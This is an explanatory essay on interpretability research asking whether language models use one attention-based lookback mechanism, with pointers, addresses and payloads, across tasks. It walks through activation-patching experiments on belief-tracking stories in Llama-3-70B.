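# Whether one attention-based lookback mechanism underlies several capabilities of language models

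## How a language model looks back: the background

A lookback is a pattern of computation inside language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. While processing a text, the model places a marker beside information that may matter later. When a later part of the text calls for that information, the model forms a matching marker there, and the match lets it retrieve the information beside the first marker. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) described this pattern in models that answer questions about what characters in short stories believe. Researchers have since reported similar patterns when models keep track of objects, filter lists, handle fictions and hypotheticals, and answer questions about images. These may all be one mechanism that a model reuses, or they may be several mechanisms that are only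 superficially alike. Telling these possibilities apart takes some knowledge of how a language model handles text.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Most language models today are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. For every token it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, which at first represents little more than the token itself. Each of the model's layers in turn adds to this vector, and the model uses the last token's final vector to make its prediction.

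Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. Each layer has two parts, an attention part and a small feed-forward network known as an MLP. If $r_t^{(\ell)}$ is the vector of token $t$ on entering layer $\ell$, then

$$r_t^{(\ell+1)} = r_t^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}_t^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}_t^{(\ell)}.$$

Because each layer adds to the vector, information that one layer writes stays available to every later layer unless some component removes it. The vector is also long enough to hold different kinds of information in different subspaces (sets of directions) without much interference. Elhage and colleagues put its length at hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. For example, the vector at the word "tea" in a story can hold the word's identity, who has the tea, and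 whether tea is the first or second drink in the story.

The MLP works on each token separately, so only attention moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads, which run in parallel and each add their output to the residual stream. Llama-3-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, according to *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024). Any of these 1,024 heads might take part in a lookback.

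Information moves between tokens only from earlier to later. In training, a model learns to predict each token of a text from the tokens before it, and a head with access to later tokens could copy the answer. Vaswani and colleagues prevented this with a mask, which sets the score of every later position to minus infinity and so gives it a weight of zero. For example, a model might read "Bob fills a mug with tea. Carla fills a cup with coffee. What is in Bob's mug?" The vectors at "tea" are the same whatever question follows, because nothing in the question can affect them.

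Layers also run in order, so a head in layer 20 can use only what earlier layers have written. If information first reaches "tea" in layer 30, no head in layer 20 can use it. Any proposed chain of copying steps has to follow both the order of the tokens and the order of the layers.

### What an attention head does

Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024), in *Formulation*, a set of course notes, take attention apart for a single token. Fix a later token $t$. For $t$ and for every token $s$ at or before it, the head computes

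$$q_t = W_Q r_t, \qquad k_s = W_K r_s, \qquad v_s = W_V r_s.$$

These are the query, the keys and the values. The matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ belong to the head and are the same at every position. The head scores each token $s$ by the dot product of its key with the query, which is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. An operation called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

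$$\alpha_{t \to s} = \frac{\exp\left(q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{u \le t} \exp\left(q_t \cdot k_u / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}.$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of a key. Dot products tend to grow with the length of the vectors, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would leave the softmax with extremely small gradients, which hampers training; hence the division. Finally the head averages the values with these weights and adds the result, after one more matrix, to the residual stream of token $t$:

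$$W_O \sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{t \to s}\, v_s.$$

An attention head's queries and keys determine where it reads, and its values, together with $W_O$, determine what it copies from there. Elhage and colleagues call the first the QK circuit and the second the OV circuit, and they use a thought experiment to show that the two can be separated. If we run a model once, record all its attention weights, and then run it again with those weights frozen, only the copying is left. In a model without MLPs, that copying is a linear function of the input.

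*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the same operation as a memory in which the weights identify the addresses that match a request, and the output is an average of the contents. Because the output is an average, a head cannot pick out one item and ignore the others entirely, though it can come very close.

### The parts of a lookback

Prakash and colleagues borrow their vocabulary from programming, where a pointer is a variable that holds a location in memory. In the text about Bob and Carla, suppose the model gives Bob an internal code meaning "first person in the story". That code, at the token "Bob", is the source reference. Attention copies it to "tea", where it serves as the address, and to the end of the question, where it serves as the pointer. The residual stream at "tea" holds both the address and the payload, which here is the drink itself.

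A head at the end of the question forms its query from the pointer, and the key at "tea" comes from the address. Because the query and key match, the head puts most of its weight on "tea", and its OV circuit brings the payload forward. This last step is the dereference. A payload can also be a reference that acts as the pointer of another lookback, and the belief-tracking experiments found such a chain.

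The pointer and address need to have a high dot product after $W_Q$ acts on the pointer and $W_K$ on the address. As Prakash and colleagues note, they need not be exact copies of the source or of each other, so the raw vectors of a working pair may look quite different.

Every attention head finds information by matching a query with keys, so reporting that a head retrieved something this way adds almost no information. The lookback claim is stronger because it also requires the matching parts of the query and key to come from the same piece of reference information, which the model has copied twice.

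Prakash and colleagues offer an untested intuition for why training would produce this mechanism. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so when the model processes "tea", no question has arrived yet. The text might go on to ask what Bob has, who has the tea, or which drink came first, or it might never mention tea again. Working out the answer to every possible question at that point would be impractical. It is more efficient to store the information with an address and leave the rest until a question supplies a pointer. This is plausible, but it only explains why information would be stored in a form that can be retrieved at later tokens. It doesn't explain why the address would be a code for order of mention rather than, for example, Bob's name.

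### A toy example

The numbers in this example are made up. A head has access to two stored items. The first has the key (4, 0) and the payload "tea", and the second has the key (0, 4) and the payload "coffee". The later token's query is (1, 0).

The dot product of the query with the first key is 1 × 4 + 0 × 0 = 4, and with the second it is 0. If we leave out the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ for simplicity, the first item gets a weight of $e^4/(e^4 + e^0)$, or about 0.98, and the second gets about 0.02, so the head's output is almost entirely "tea". (With the division, the weights would be about 0.94 and 0.06, and the output would still be mostly "tea".) If the query is changed to (0, 1) and everything else stays the same, the weights swap and the head fetches "coffee".

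There are other ways to change the outcome.

| Change | Weight on first item | Weight on second item | Fetched |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.02 | tea |
| Query becomes (0, 1) | 0.02 | 0.98 | coffee |
| The items exchange keys | 0.02 | 0.98 | coffee |
| The items exchange payloads | 0.98 | 0.02 | coffee |
| The items exchange keys and payloads | 0.02 | 0.98 | tea |

Three different changes produce the answer "coffee", so someone who saw only the answers could not tell whether the pointer, the addresses or the payloads had changed. The last row could mislead in another way, because the head reads from a different place but the answer stays the same.

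### Interchange interventions

In a toy example, researchers can write a new query by hand, but in a real model nobody knows in advance which few thousand numbers mean "second person in the story", so they take the numbers from the model itself. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) define the method in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* and call it an interchange intervention; it is also commonly called activation patching. Researchers run the model on two inputs, save an internal state from one run, put it in place of the same state in the other run, and observe the output. Prakash and colleagues call the input whose run receives the saved state the original input, and the one that supplies it the counterfactual input. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) suggests that for neural networks it may be more natural to consider only interventions of this sort,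 which set a variable to a value that actually arises in the model.

A good counterfactual input makes rival explanations predict different answers. Suppose that in the toy example the counterfactual run has the same two keys, the payloads "milk" and "juice", and the query (0, 1), so that its own answer is "juice". Moving only its query into the original run yields "coffee", because the transplanted query now selects among the original payloads. Moving the head's whole output yields "juice". Neither run produces "coffee" on its own, so that answer is hard to explain unless the transplanted state encodes where to read. The search for pointers in the belief-tracking stories relies on this kind of design.

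To score many such trials, a researcher writes the hypothesis as a small program with named variables, such as "pointer" and "payload". The researcher then swaps the value of a variable in the program and makes the same swap in the model state hypothesized to represent that variable. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of trials in which the program and the model give the same output.

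A tiny network from Geiger and colleagues shows why this is more demanding than checking answers. The network has two inputs and should output "true" only if both are true. The hypothesis is that its first internal unit represents the first input and its second unit represents the second, but each unit is also slightly affected by the other input. When both inputs are true, the units have the values 0.50 and 0.55, and their sum exceeds the threshold of 1. Replacing the first unit's value with 0.45, its value when the first input is true and the second is false, lowers the sum to exactly 1.00, so the network outputs "false". Under the hypothesis, the output should still be "true", because the first input is true in both runs. Six of the 32 possible swaps fail, so IIA is 81.25 per cent even though the network gives the correct output for all four possible inputs.

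One problem with the example is that no input to that network produces 0.45 and 0.55 together, though each number arises naturally on its own. The same problem can occur on a much larger scale in large models.

How much to replace is a choice. The coarsest option is the entire residual vector of a token at one layer. If the answer changes as predicted, the relevant information was somewhere in that vector, along with everything else the vector holds. A finer option is to replace only a subspace. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes the operation in general form: convert the vector to new coordinates, exchange some of them, convert back. Prakash and colleagues write it with a projection matrix $P$ that keeps only the chosen directions,

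$$h_{\text{new}} = P\,h_{\text{counterfactual}} + (I - P)\,h_{\text{original}},$$

where $I$ leaves a vector unchanged. The number of chosen directions is the rank of the subspace. IIA carries over without difficulty, and *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives the definition for this case, remarking that a perfect score is unlikely for networks trained on complex tasks. The difficulty lies in finding the subspace. Prakash and colleagues search for it by training a mask that selects directions, and the training rewards exactly the answer that the hypothesis predicts. A high score on the training examples would therefore prove little, so they validate on 80 examples separate from the 80 used for training.

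Researchers can also intervene on a single head. Replacing its output changes everything the head contributes at that token, which combines the effects of where it read and what it copied. Replacing its query, its keys or its values alone separates these effects, and these interventions correspond to the rows of the table above.

### Induction heads

Interpretability researchers knew of a similar mechanism, the induction head, well before the lookback. An induction head continues repeated sequences. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, the head raises the probability of B. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by two properties, which it tests on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and its output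 makes the model more likely to predict that token next (copying).

Such heads are not rare. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* measured how much attention each head of Llama-3-8B gives, on random sequences, to the tokens that prefix matching would select. About 3 per cent of the heads scored 0.3 or higher, and some scored as high as 0.98. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second type that attends to the ends of multi-token words and copies the whole word rather than a single token.

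The mechanism requires two heads in different layers. Olsson and colleagues use the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". An early head copies information about each token to the token after it, so "sat" also carries the information that "cat" came before it. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "cat" forms a query that matches this information, attends to "sat" and copies that token. In lookback terms, "sat" holds both an address and a payload.

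Prakash and colleagues nevertheless say that the two mechanisms differ fundamentally. With an induction head, the model copies the information about "cat" only to the following token, and the second "cat" matches simply because it is the same word. In a lookback, the model copies the reference to both the token that stores the information and the token that retrieves it.

The additional copying step changes what a head can do, though "fundamentally" is a strong word for it. An induction head needs a token, or something close to it, to appear a second time. A lookback can start from the colon at the end of a prompt, whose only connection to Bob or his tea is a reference that earlier heads have copied there. An experimenter could test this difference by stopping those earlier heads from writing to the retrieving token. A lookback should then lose its target, while a plain induction head should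 work as before.

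## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

Prakash and colleagues call the lookback "pervasive" and credit it with "a foundational role for in-context reasoning", meaning reasoning about information in the prompt. Their evidence comes from stories about what characters believe, where they found three lookbacks. One finds the position of the drink that belongs to a given character and container, another fetches the word for that drink, and the last handles statements about who can see whom. They repeated the experiments on two other models, though without the subspace searches, and ran some of them on BigToM, an existing set of belief stories. This is good evidence that the lookback is pervasive in belief tracking. But sorting a list and following a recipe are also in-context reasoning, and results on belief stories can't show that models do those the same way.

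Results from other tasks might show it, but only once it is clear what "the same way" means.

### Three meanings of "the same mechanism"

Interpretability researchers have mostly studied when mechanisms count as the same by comparing different models on one task. They call the hypothesis that separately trained networks develop similar internals "universality". *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds, based on whether networks share outputs, computational steps, the information in their representations, or specialised components, and notes that each is usually a matter of degree. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes a coarser distinction between weak universality, where only the algorithms converge, and strong universality, where the internal representations also converge.

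The question is whether one model uses the same lookback mechanism for several tasks. Comparing outputs can't answer it, because different tasks have different answers. We can instead compare the algorithm, the internal code and the components that the model uses for each task.

The weakest claim is that the model follows the same algorithm in each task, possibly with different parts. To test this for stories and lists, a researcher writes one program with a pointer, an address and a payload, then runs interchange interventions separately within each task. The claim fails if moving the supposed pointer from one list prompt to another does not redirect the retrieval, or if the heads that should copy the reference to the later token are unnecessary. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) treats shared function as the minimal standard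 for calling two circuits the same, and lists relations to other components as another way they can correspond. A lookback has to meet both standards, because its definition includes what earlier heads have copied.

A stronger claim is that the tasks share an internal code. The vector that means "second" in a story about drinks would then also mean "second" in a list of fruit, and a researcher could move it from a run on the story into a run on the list. The claim fails if the transplanted vector does no better than a random one, provided that vectors from other lists do work in the same place. If those fail too, the researcher may have patched the wrong layer. Because transfer can be partial, the test also needs a threshold, preferably one chosen in advance. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, study how models keep an object's real colour apart from its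 colour in a painting, a belief or a memory. They scored transfer between such contexts on a scale where 0 is the effect of a random subspace and 1 is the control a subspace has over the context it was trained on, and they set the threshold at 0.7 before testing. Despite the title, they explicitly claim only that the contexts share one subspace for selecting which value to read, not that the whole mechanism is unitary.

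The remaining claim is that the model uses the same attention heads for different tasks. To test this, a researcher can find the heads that the model needs for stories, ablate them while the model filters lists, and compare the damage with that from ablating the same number of other heads. If the model filters lists as well as before, the claim is false.

This claim is easier to state for one model than for several. Within a single model, head 5 of layer 20 has the same weights whatever text it processes. But a head's number within its layer is arbitrary, as Trott points out, so there is no reason to expect head 5 of layer 20 to do the same job in two models. Individual neurons rarely match either. Gurnee and colleagues compared five copies of GPT-2 medium that differed only in their random starting point, and 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in one copy passed their threshold for having counterparts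 in the others.

### Why the claims need separate evidence

A model can use the same algorithm on two tasks but encode the information differently. On BigToM, Prakash and colleagues again found a pointer at the final token that encoded the position of the correct answer, but the subspaces that held it differed significantly from those in their own stories. Since the encoding changed between two sets of belief stories, it may also differ between stories and lists. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) reports a similar result in small networks trained on group composition, a generalisation of operations such as clock arithmetic. All the networks used a variant of one algorithm, but even networks with the same architecture could learn different sets of representations.

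A shared code does not imply shared heads either. All the heads in a layer read the same residual stream, so two of them can use the same code. Steele and colleagues found that one small subspace controls whether the model gives an object's real colour or its painted one, but that different heads write the two colours to the output. They compared eight heads for each colour and found no overlap in any of three models. They compared only heads that write the answer, so the heads that select the colour might still be shared.

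Finding the same attention head in two tasks also doesn't establish that both use a lookback. A head that copies whatever it attends to could perform the last step of a lookback in one task and the last step of a quite different procedure in the other. The overlap would then show little more than that the model reuses the head.

### How much of the behaviour it explains

Even if all three claims were true, the lookback might explain only a small part of what the model does. Prakash and colleagues screened fifteen models, chose the three that answered more than 80 per cent of the questions correctly both with and without statements about visibility, and then experimented only on stories the model got right. A high IIA is therefore evidence about how capable models succeed at an easy task. When they added a third character, container and drink, none of the three models consistently solved the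 version with visibility statements, so they could look for the mechanism only in the version without those statements.

Interchange interventions also can't show that a model needs the lookback. Changing a state can change the answer even if the model has another way to reach the answer when that state is missing. Ablation tests this more directly. If a model still answers most questions after a researcher blocks the lookback, most of its behaviour does not depend on the lookback.

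The same average result can come from different mechanisms. Suppose that moving the pointer has the predicted effect on 70 prompts out of 100. The model may use a lookback on those 70 and something else on the other 30, or it may use a lookback on all 100 alongside a second mechanism that sometimes overrides it. Reporting the results by type of prompt, with ablations for each, would help distinguish these cases.

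### Choosing a level of description

Whether two procedures are "the same algorithm" depends on how much detail the description keeps, and descriptions that give different answers can both be right. Researchers had found qualitatively different circuits in networks that learned modular addition (clock arithmetic). *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes such networks more abstractly and finds one algorithm in all of them, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem.

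Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, argue that a definition of equivalence needs to specify a level of abstraction. They hand-coded six ways for a transformer to check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, four by sorting and two by counting. They generated 100 variants of each and scored how hard it was to tell the methods apart by their internal representations. Pairs of different sorting methods scored 0.43 on average, while sorting and counting methods scored 0.01. One could reasonably count six algorithms or two, depending on the level of abstraction.

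The lookback raises the same difficulty. Two of the lookbacks in the belief stories match codes for order of mention, while the visibility lookback matches a code for who can see whom. If the description has to name the kind of reference, this one task already contains more than one mechanism. But all three lookbacks are instances of one algorithm if the description only requires two copies of some reference, with a payload beside the earlier copy. This looser description seems better for a claim about many tasks, since a task about a list of fruit has no characters who could see one another. It matters most that the description stays the same throughout, because a researcher who drops details whenever two tasks differ will always end up with one mechanism.

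Comparisons between tasks also need a control, since two tasks may look moderately alike just because the same model performs both. When Sun and Toneva compared how GPT-2 predicts ordinary text with how it identifies parts of speech, the similarity score over all tokens was 0.48, before they had picked out any tokens they expected to be similar.

### Is the claim trivial?

A sceptic could object that the claim is true of any transformer, since all attention matches queries with keys. The requirement that pointer and address come from one source is part of the answer. The rest is that a model could solve the same tasks in at least three other ways, all of which use attention:

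- It could carry the answer forward directly, so that the final token receives "tea" without ever having held a pointer to it.
- If the question comes first, it could decide on reading "tea" that this is the answer and store a flag there. The final token then looks for whatever has a flag. Experiments on list filtering have found a strategy of this kind.
- It could rewrite the whole described state after each change, for instance at the full stop of the latest sentence, and answer from the newest version. Experiments on stories in which things change count against this.

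One pair of prompts can distinguish all four strategies. The original prompt is "Find Bob's drink. Bob fills a mug with tea. Carla fills a cup with coffee. Answer:", and the correct answer is "tea". The counterfactual prompt replaces "Bob's drink" with "Carla's drink" and tea and coffee with milk and juice, so the correct answer is "juice". A researcher patches the vectors at the two drink words, the vector at the final token, or both. The table applies to a layer where the drink words and any flags or rewritten state are complete, and where the final token has its pointer but the model has not yet used it to fetch anything. If the model instead carries the answer forward, the answer is already at the final token.

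| Strategy | Drink words patched | Final token patched | Both patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback | milk | coffee | juice |
| Answer carried forward | tea | juice | juice |
| Early flag | juice | tea | juice |
| Whole state rewritten | tea | coffee | coffee |

If the model uses a lookback, patching the drink words leaves the pointer to Bob's drink in place, but that drink is now milk. Patching the final token brings in a pointer to Carla's drink, which is coffee in the original story. If the model uses an early flag, the flag moves with the drink words, and the final token carries nothing specific to either story because the model uses it to look for a flag in both runs. If the model rewrites the state, patching the drink words has no effect because the model reads from an unpatched token.

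As in the toy example, the most informative results are answers that neither run gives on its own, here "milk" and "coffee". Patching both places is much less informative because three of the four strategies produce "juice".

Patching a single layer isn't enough, though. Once a lookback has fetched its payload, the final token holds the answer, so the results look the same as if the answer had been carried forward. The researcher has to patch layer after layer and look for a range in which patching the final token yields "coffee" before later layers yield "juice". In the belief stories the question comes last, so the model can't mark the answer while reading the story, and those experiments can't show which strategy it would use if both were available. The model might also use a pointer to read from a rewritten state. The disagreement would then be about where the payload is stored, and patching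 the full stop would settle it.

Prakash and colleagues used these three patches on the visibility lookback. Their counterfactual changed whether one character could see the other, which should change the answer from "unknown" to a drink. Patching the visibility sentence alone worked in layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer tokens alone worked after layer 31. Between those ranges, neither patch worked alone, but patching both did. They attribute this to a pointer from one run not matching an address from the other. That is plausible, but information that moved gradually over those layers might leave the same gap, since each patch alone would replace only part of it. The drinks design avoids this problem because it leads to a specific new answer, whereas the visibility design leads to no change.

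### Limits on the search for a match

The triviality objection has a more serious version. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defines what it takes for a network to implement an algorithm. The researcher first re-describes the network's internal variables using a translation from some permitted class, then groups the new variables so that each group stands for a variable of the algorithm. The network implements the algorithm if interventions on the groups have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the algorithm.

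Whether a model matches a row of the table depends heavily on which translations are permitted. Geiger and colleagues discuss a proof by Sutter and colleagues that, if any translation is permitted, every network that solves a task and meets some mild conditions implements every algorithm for that task. These translations are extremely convoluted, and in practice even multi-layer reversible networks failed to learn them. Still, a researcher with a flexible enough search could in principle make a model match any row. Prakash and colleagues allow only linear subspaces, which removes the worst of this freedom, but the search could still find a subspace that works only on the prompts it used.

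Geiger and colleagues accept the permissive definition of implementation but hold that a good explanation should also predict what the system does in new cases. Their example is a child who can say whether two shapes match in the same way as two faces. If she is comparing relations, she should also be able to do this with arrows, and if she can't, the first test did not measure the intended ability. A lookback can be tested similarly by fixing the subspace after the search and then trying it with new names, new wording and longer stories. Testing for a shared code also requires using that fixed subspace in another task. The weaker claim of a shared algorithm allows a new search in each task, but each search could find a match by accident, so each result needs to be tested on its own new prompts.

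## Finding a lookback in one task: what story characters believe

Prakash and colleagues searched for lookbacks using short stories in which two people each prepare a drink. The stories test whether a model can track what a character believes, which is part of what psychologists call theory of mind. This is hard because a character who missed an event may have no belief about it, or a false one.

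### The stories and the models

In a typical story, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. One question is "What does Carla believe the cup contains?", and the answer is coffee. If the question is about the bottle instead, the answer is "unknown", because under the prompt's instructions, characters form beliefs only about actions they perform or observe. Other stories also state who can observe whom.

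This dataset, CausalToM, has four templates, one without visibility sentences and three with them. Each template allows four questions, one for each pairing of a person with a container. The templates draw on lists of 103 names, 21 containers and 23 drinks.

Prakash and colleagues wrote new stories, called CausalToM, because existing ones are hard to change one detail at a time. They cite a BigToM story in which a gate releases water and a flood follows. If the gate stays shut in the counterfactual version, the rest of the story, including the flood, no longer makes sense. In CausalToM, any name, container or drink can change without affecting anything else, but the stories all read alike.

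The analysis covered three models. Over ten runs of 100 stories each, Llama-3-70B-Instruct answered 95 per cent of the questions correctly without visibility sentences and 92 per cent with them. The figures were 96 and 91 per cent for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and 88 and 97 per cent for Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. Many smaller models did far worse. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for instance, scored 35 and 9 per cent.

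Most of the detailed results come from Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers and represents each token with 8,192 numbers. Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories, and the model answered correctly on all of them before any patching. With 80 pairs, even a perfect score is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 4 per cent.

### Tracing the information

Prakash and colleagues began with a coarse form of patching. In one pair of inputs, the original story is about David and Carla but the question asks about Bob, so the model answers "unknown". The counterfactual only changes David's name to Bob, which makes the answer "beer". They moved the vectors of individual tokens from the counterfactual run into the original run, layer by layer, and looked for places where the answer changed to "beer". They did the same for containers and drinks.

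Information about the person and the container reached the final token first, and information about the drink replaced it in later layers. The drink information moved directly from the drink word to the final token.

This narrows down where to look, but it doesn't show what the final token holds before information about the drink reaches it. The token might hold the name "Bob", a code for the first person in the story, or something else.

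### From a hypothesis to a test

Prakash and colleagues identified the information using causal abstraction, the procedure described earlier. They wrote their hypothesis as an algorithm, matched its variables to internal states of the model, made the same swaps in the algorithm and the model, and compared the outputs.

Their algorithm relies on ordering IDs, codes that Dai and colleagues identified in 2024. An ordering ID marks whether a person, container or drink was the first or second of its kind in the story. Bob, the bottle and the beer each get a 1, while Carla, the cup and the coffee each get a 2. The algorithm then copies the codes of each person and container to the drink that goes with them. This gives "beer" the address (1, 1) and "coffee" the address (2, 2), with the person's code first.

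The question about Carla and the cup produces the pointer (2, 2). In the binding lookback, this pointer matches the address at "coffee", and the payload is the drink's own ordering ID, 2. That payload becomes the pointer of the answer lookback, which finds the drink word whose ordering ID is 2 and fetches the word itself:

$$(2,2)\;\xrightarrow{\text{binding lookback}}\;2\;\xrightarrow{\text{answer lookback}}\;\text{coffee}.$$

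This takes more steps than necessary. The binding lookback has already found the right token, so an algorithm could fetch "coffee" at that point. The evidence that the model uses a pointer is stronger than the evidence that it takes both steps.

The algorithm is also incomplete. A question about Carla and the bottle produces the pointer (2, 1), which matches neither address. The right answer is "unknown", but the published pseudocode doesn't cover this case, so it doesn't explain how the model recognises that there is no drink to find.

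### Coffee, beer and tea

The clearest result concerns the final token, the colon after "Answer". In the original story above, Bob fills the bottle with beer before Carla fills the cup with coffee. In the counterfactual story, Carla first fills the cup with tea, and then Bob fills the bottle with water. Both prompts ask what Carla believes the cup contains, so the original answer is coffee and the counterfactual answer is tea.

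Prakash and colleagues replaced the vector at the final token of the original run with the one from the counterfactual run, one layer at a time. The result depends on what that vector holds:

- If it holds the answer itself, the patched model should say "tea".
- If it holds the ordering ID of the answer, that code is 1, because tea is the first drink in the counterfactual story. The first drink in the original story is beer, so the patched model should say "beer".
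- If it holds only the names "Carla" and "cup", nothing should change, because both questions contain the same names. The patched model should still say "coffee".

When they patched layers 34 to 52, the model said "beer" almost every time. After layer 56, it said "tea" almost every time.

Beer is not the answer to either question and does not appear in the counterfactual story, so the transplanted vector must have held a pointer rather than the word itself. By layer 56 the model has used the pointer to fetch the payload, so the same patch at that layer transfers the counterfactual drink. The answer lookback must therefore take place between layers 52 and 56.

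Prakash, Shapira and colleagues conclude in *LLMs use Lookbacks to solve simple Theory of Mind tasks* that models seem to follow a coherent algorithm here rather than rely on memorisation. The beer result supports this for the CausalToM stories. The model's answer follows a simple rule even when half of its computation comes from a different story, and no training text could have taught it what to answer in that case.

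### From a vector to a subspace

Patching the whole vector replaces 8,192 numbers, most of which are probably unrelated to the pointer. Prakash and colleagues used Desiderata-based Component Masking to find the relevant part of the vector.

*Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata* (2023) introduced the method for finding the parts of a model that do a particular job. The researcher describes the job through examples, called desiderata, each with an original input, an alternative input and a target output. The model should produce the target when the right parts are patched, meaning that their activations are replaced with those from the run on the alternative input. Every part has a weight between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the weights until patching the selected parts produces the targets.

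The choice of targets determines what the search finds. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) applied the method to attention heads in prompts about objects in labelled boxes. The logic is the same as in the beer and tea example. When the target was the object from the alternative run, the search found heads that carry the object itself. When the target was the original object in the box that the alternative run asked about, it found heads that carry the label of the queried box.

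In the belief stories, the weights apply to directions in the residual stream instead of heads. Prakash and colleagues first collected the vectors at the chosen token and layer for 500 stories. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix technique, then gave them a set of perpendicular directions along which those vectors vary. Each direction $i$ got a weight $m_i$, and training minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\text{logit}(\text{expected answer}) + \lambda \sum_i m_i.$$

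The logit is the model's score for a word before the softmax turns scores into probabilities. The first term favors directions that push the patched model towards the expected answer, such as "beer". The second term adds a penalty $\lambda$ for each direction, so a direction that contributes too little loses its weight. Training made one pass through 80 pairs in batches of four, for only 20 updates. At the end, they rounded each weight to 0 or 1, and the directions with a 1 formed the subspace.

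The answer pointer needed 20 directions and the answer payload 33, each less than half a per cent of the 8,192 available. These numbers depend on how the search is run. The 2025 preprint by Prakash and colleagues reported 9 and 30 directions for the same experiment. A higher penalty on each direction gives a smaller subspace, and the search could also settle on different directions that work about equally well. The important result for the lookback claim is that a small subspace is enough to redirect the model.

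The subspaces also gave a rough indication of which attention heads might be involved. For every head, Prakash and colleagues measured how strongly its query matrix reads from the pointer subspace and how strongly its value matrix reads from the payload subspace. The strongest alignments were in later layers, as expected if heads there perform the answer lookback. But this is a comparison of weights, so a head can align strongly with a subspace and still contribute little to the answer.

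### The binding lookback

The beer result shows that the final token holds a pointer. Finding out where the pointer came from, and whether its address came from the same source, requires patches earlier in the story.

Prakash and colleagues used the same pair of stories to look for the source references. They patched the words for the people and containers, so that "Carla" and "cup" carried the code 1 from the counterfactual story instead of 2. They ran this experiment in two ways.

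In one version, they held the vectors at the drink words at their original values, so the addresses stayed the same while the pointer changed from (2, 2) to (1, 1), which leads to beer. The model did output "beer" when they patched layers 20 to 34.

In the other version, they let the drink words change too. If the addresses are copies of the same codes, "coffee" should now have the address (1, 1), which matches the new pointer, so the answer should stay coffee. Indeed, the answer no longer switched to beer.

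Together, these results are the most direct evidence that one reference supplies both the pointer and the address, which is what distinguishes a lookback from ordinary attention. If the addresses had come from somewhere else, releasing the drink words would not have changed the model's answer from "beer". Either result alone would be much weaker evidence, because the switch to beer shows only that the pointer depends on those words, and an unchanged answer could just mean that the patch had no effect.

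To find the addresses, the researchers used a counterfactual story with the same people, containers and drinks but with the two events in reverse order. They replaced the vector at "beer" with the vector at "beer" from the reversed story, and did the same for "coffee". This swaps the codes without changing the words, so "beer" now carries 2s and "coffee" carries 1s. The pointer for Carla and the cup is still (2, 2), so it now leads to beer. The results matched this prediction best in layers 33 to 38. In earlier layers, the vectors hold little more than the word itself, which is the same in both stories, so replacing them could not produce this result.

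| What the patch changes | Tokens patched | Expected answer | Layers in Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source references | People and containers, with drink words held fixed | beer | 20–34 |
| Binding addresses and payloads | Drink words | beer | 33–38 |
| Answer pointer | Final token | beer | 34–52 |
| Answer payload | Final token | tea | after 56 |

In all of these experiments, the person, container and drink that belong together have the same number. The pointer might therefore contain a single code for "first event" or "second event" instead of separate codes for the person and the container. Questions with the answer "unknown" make it possible to test which it contains, because they combine a person from one event with a container from the other.

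In one such case from Prakash and colleagues, Carla fills the cup with tea and then Bob fills the bottle with water. The model is asked what Carla believes the bottle contains. The pointer is (1, 2), for the first person and the second container, and the answer is "unknown". If a patch changes only the person's code, the pointer becomes (2, 2) and the answer should be water. If it changes only the container's code, the pointer becomes (1, 1) and the answer should be tea. Prakash and colleagues ran both experiments and used the results to locate the two codes separately. In the question itself, a subspace of at most 5 directions was enough for the person's code, and one of at most 7 was enough for the container's.

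It is less certain that the model uses two lookbacks in a row. The final token might keep the codes for Carla and the cup until layer 52 and then use them to fetch the drink in one step. Patching the final token would still produce "beer" and then "tea", because the first person in a CausalToM story always has the first drink.

The drink-word experiment gives some support for two steps. The patch's effect is strongest only up to layer 38, which suggests that the model has read something from the drink words by then, well before it fetches the drink itself. But this result doesn't quite fit the proposed algorithm either. The patch also moves each drink's ordering ID, which is supposed to be the address for the answer lookback. With pointer 2 at the final token and address 2 now at "beer", the patch should keep producing "beer" until about layer 52. It isn't clear why the effect weakens so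 much earlier.

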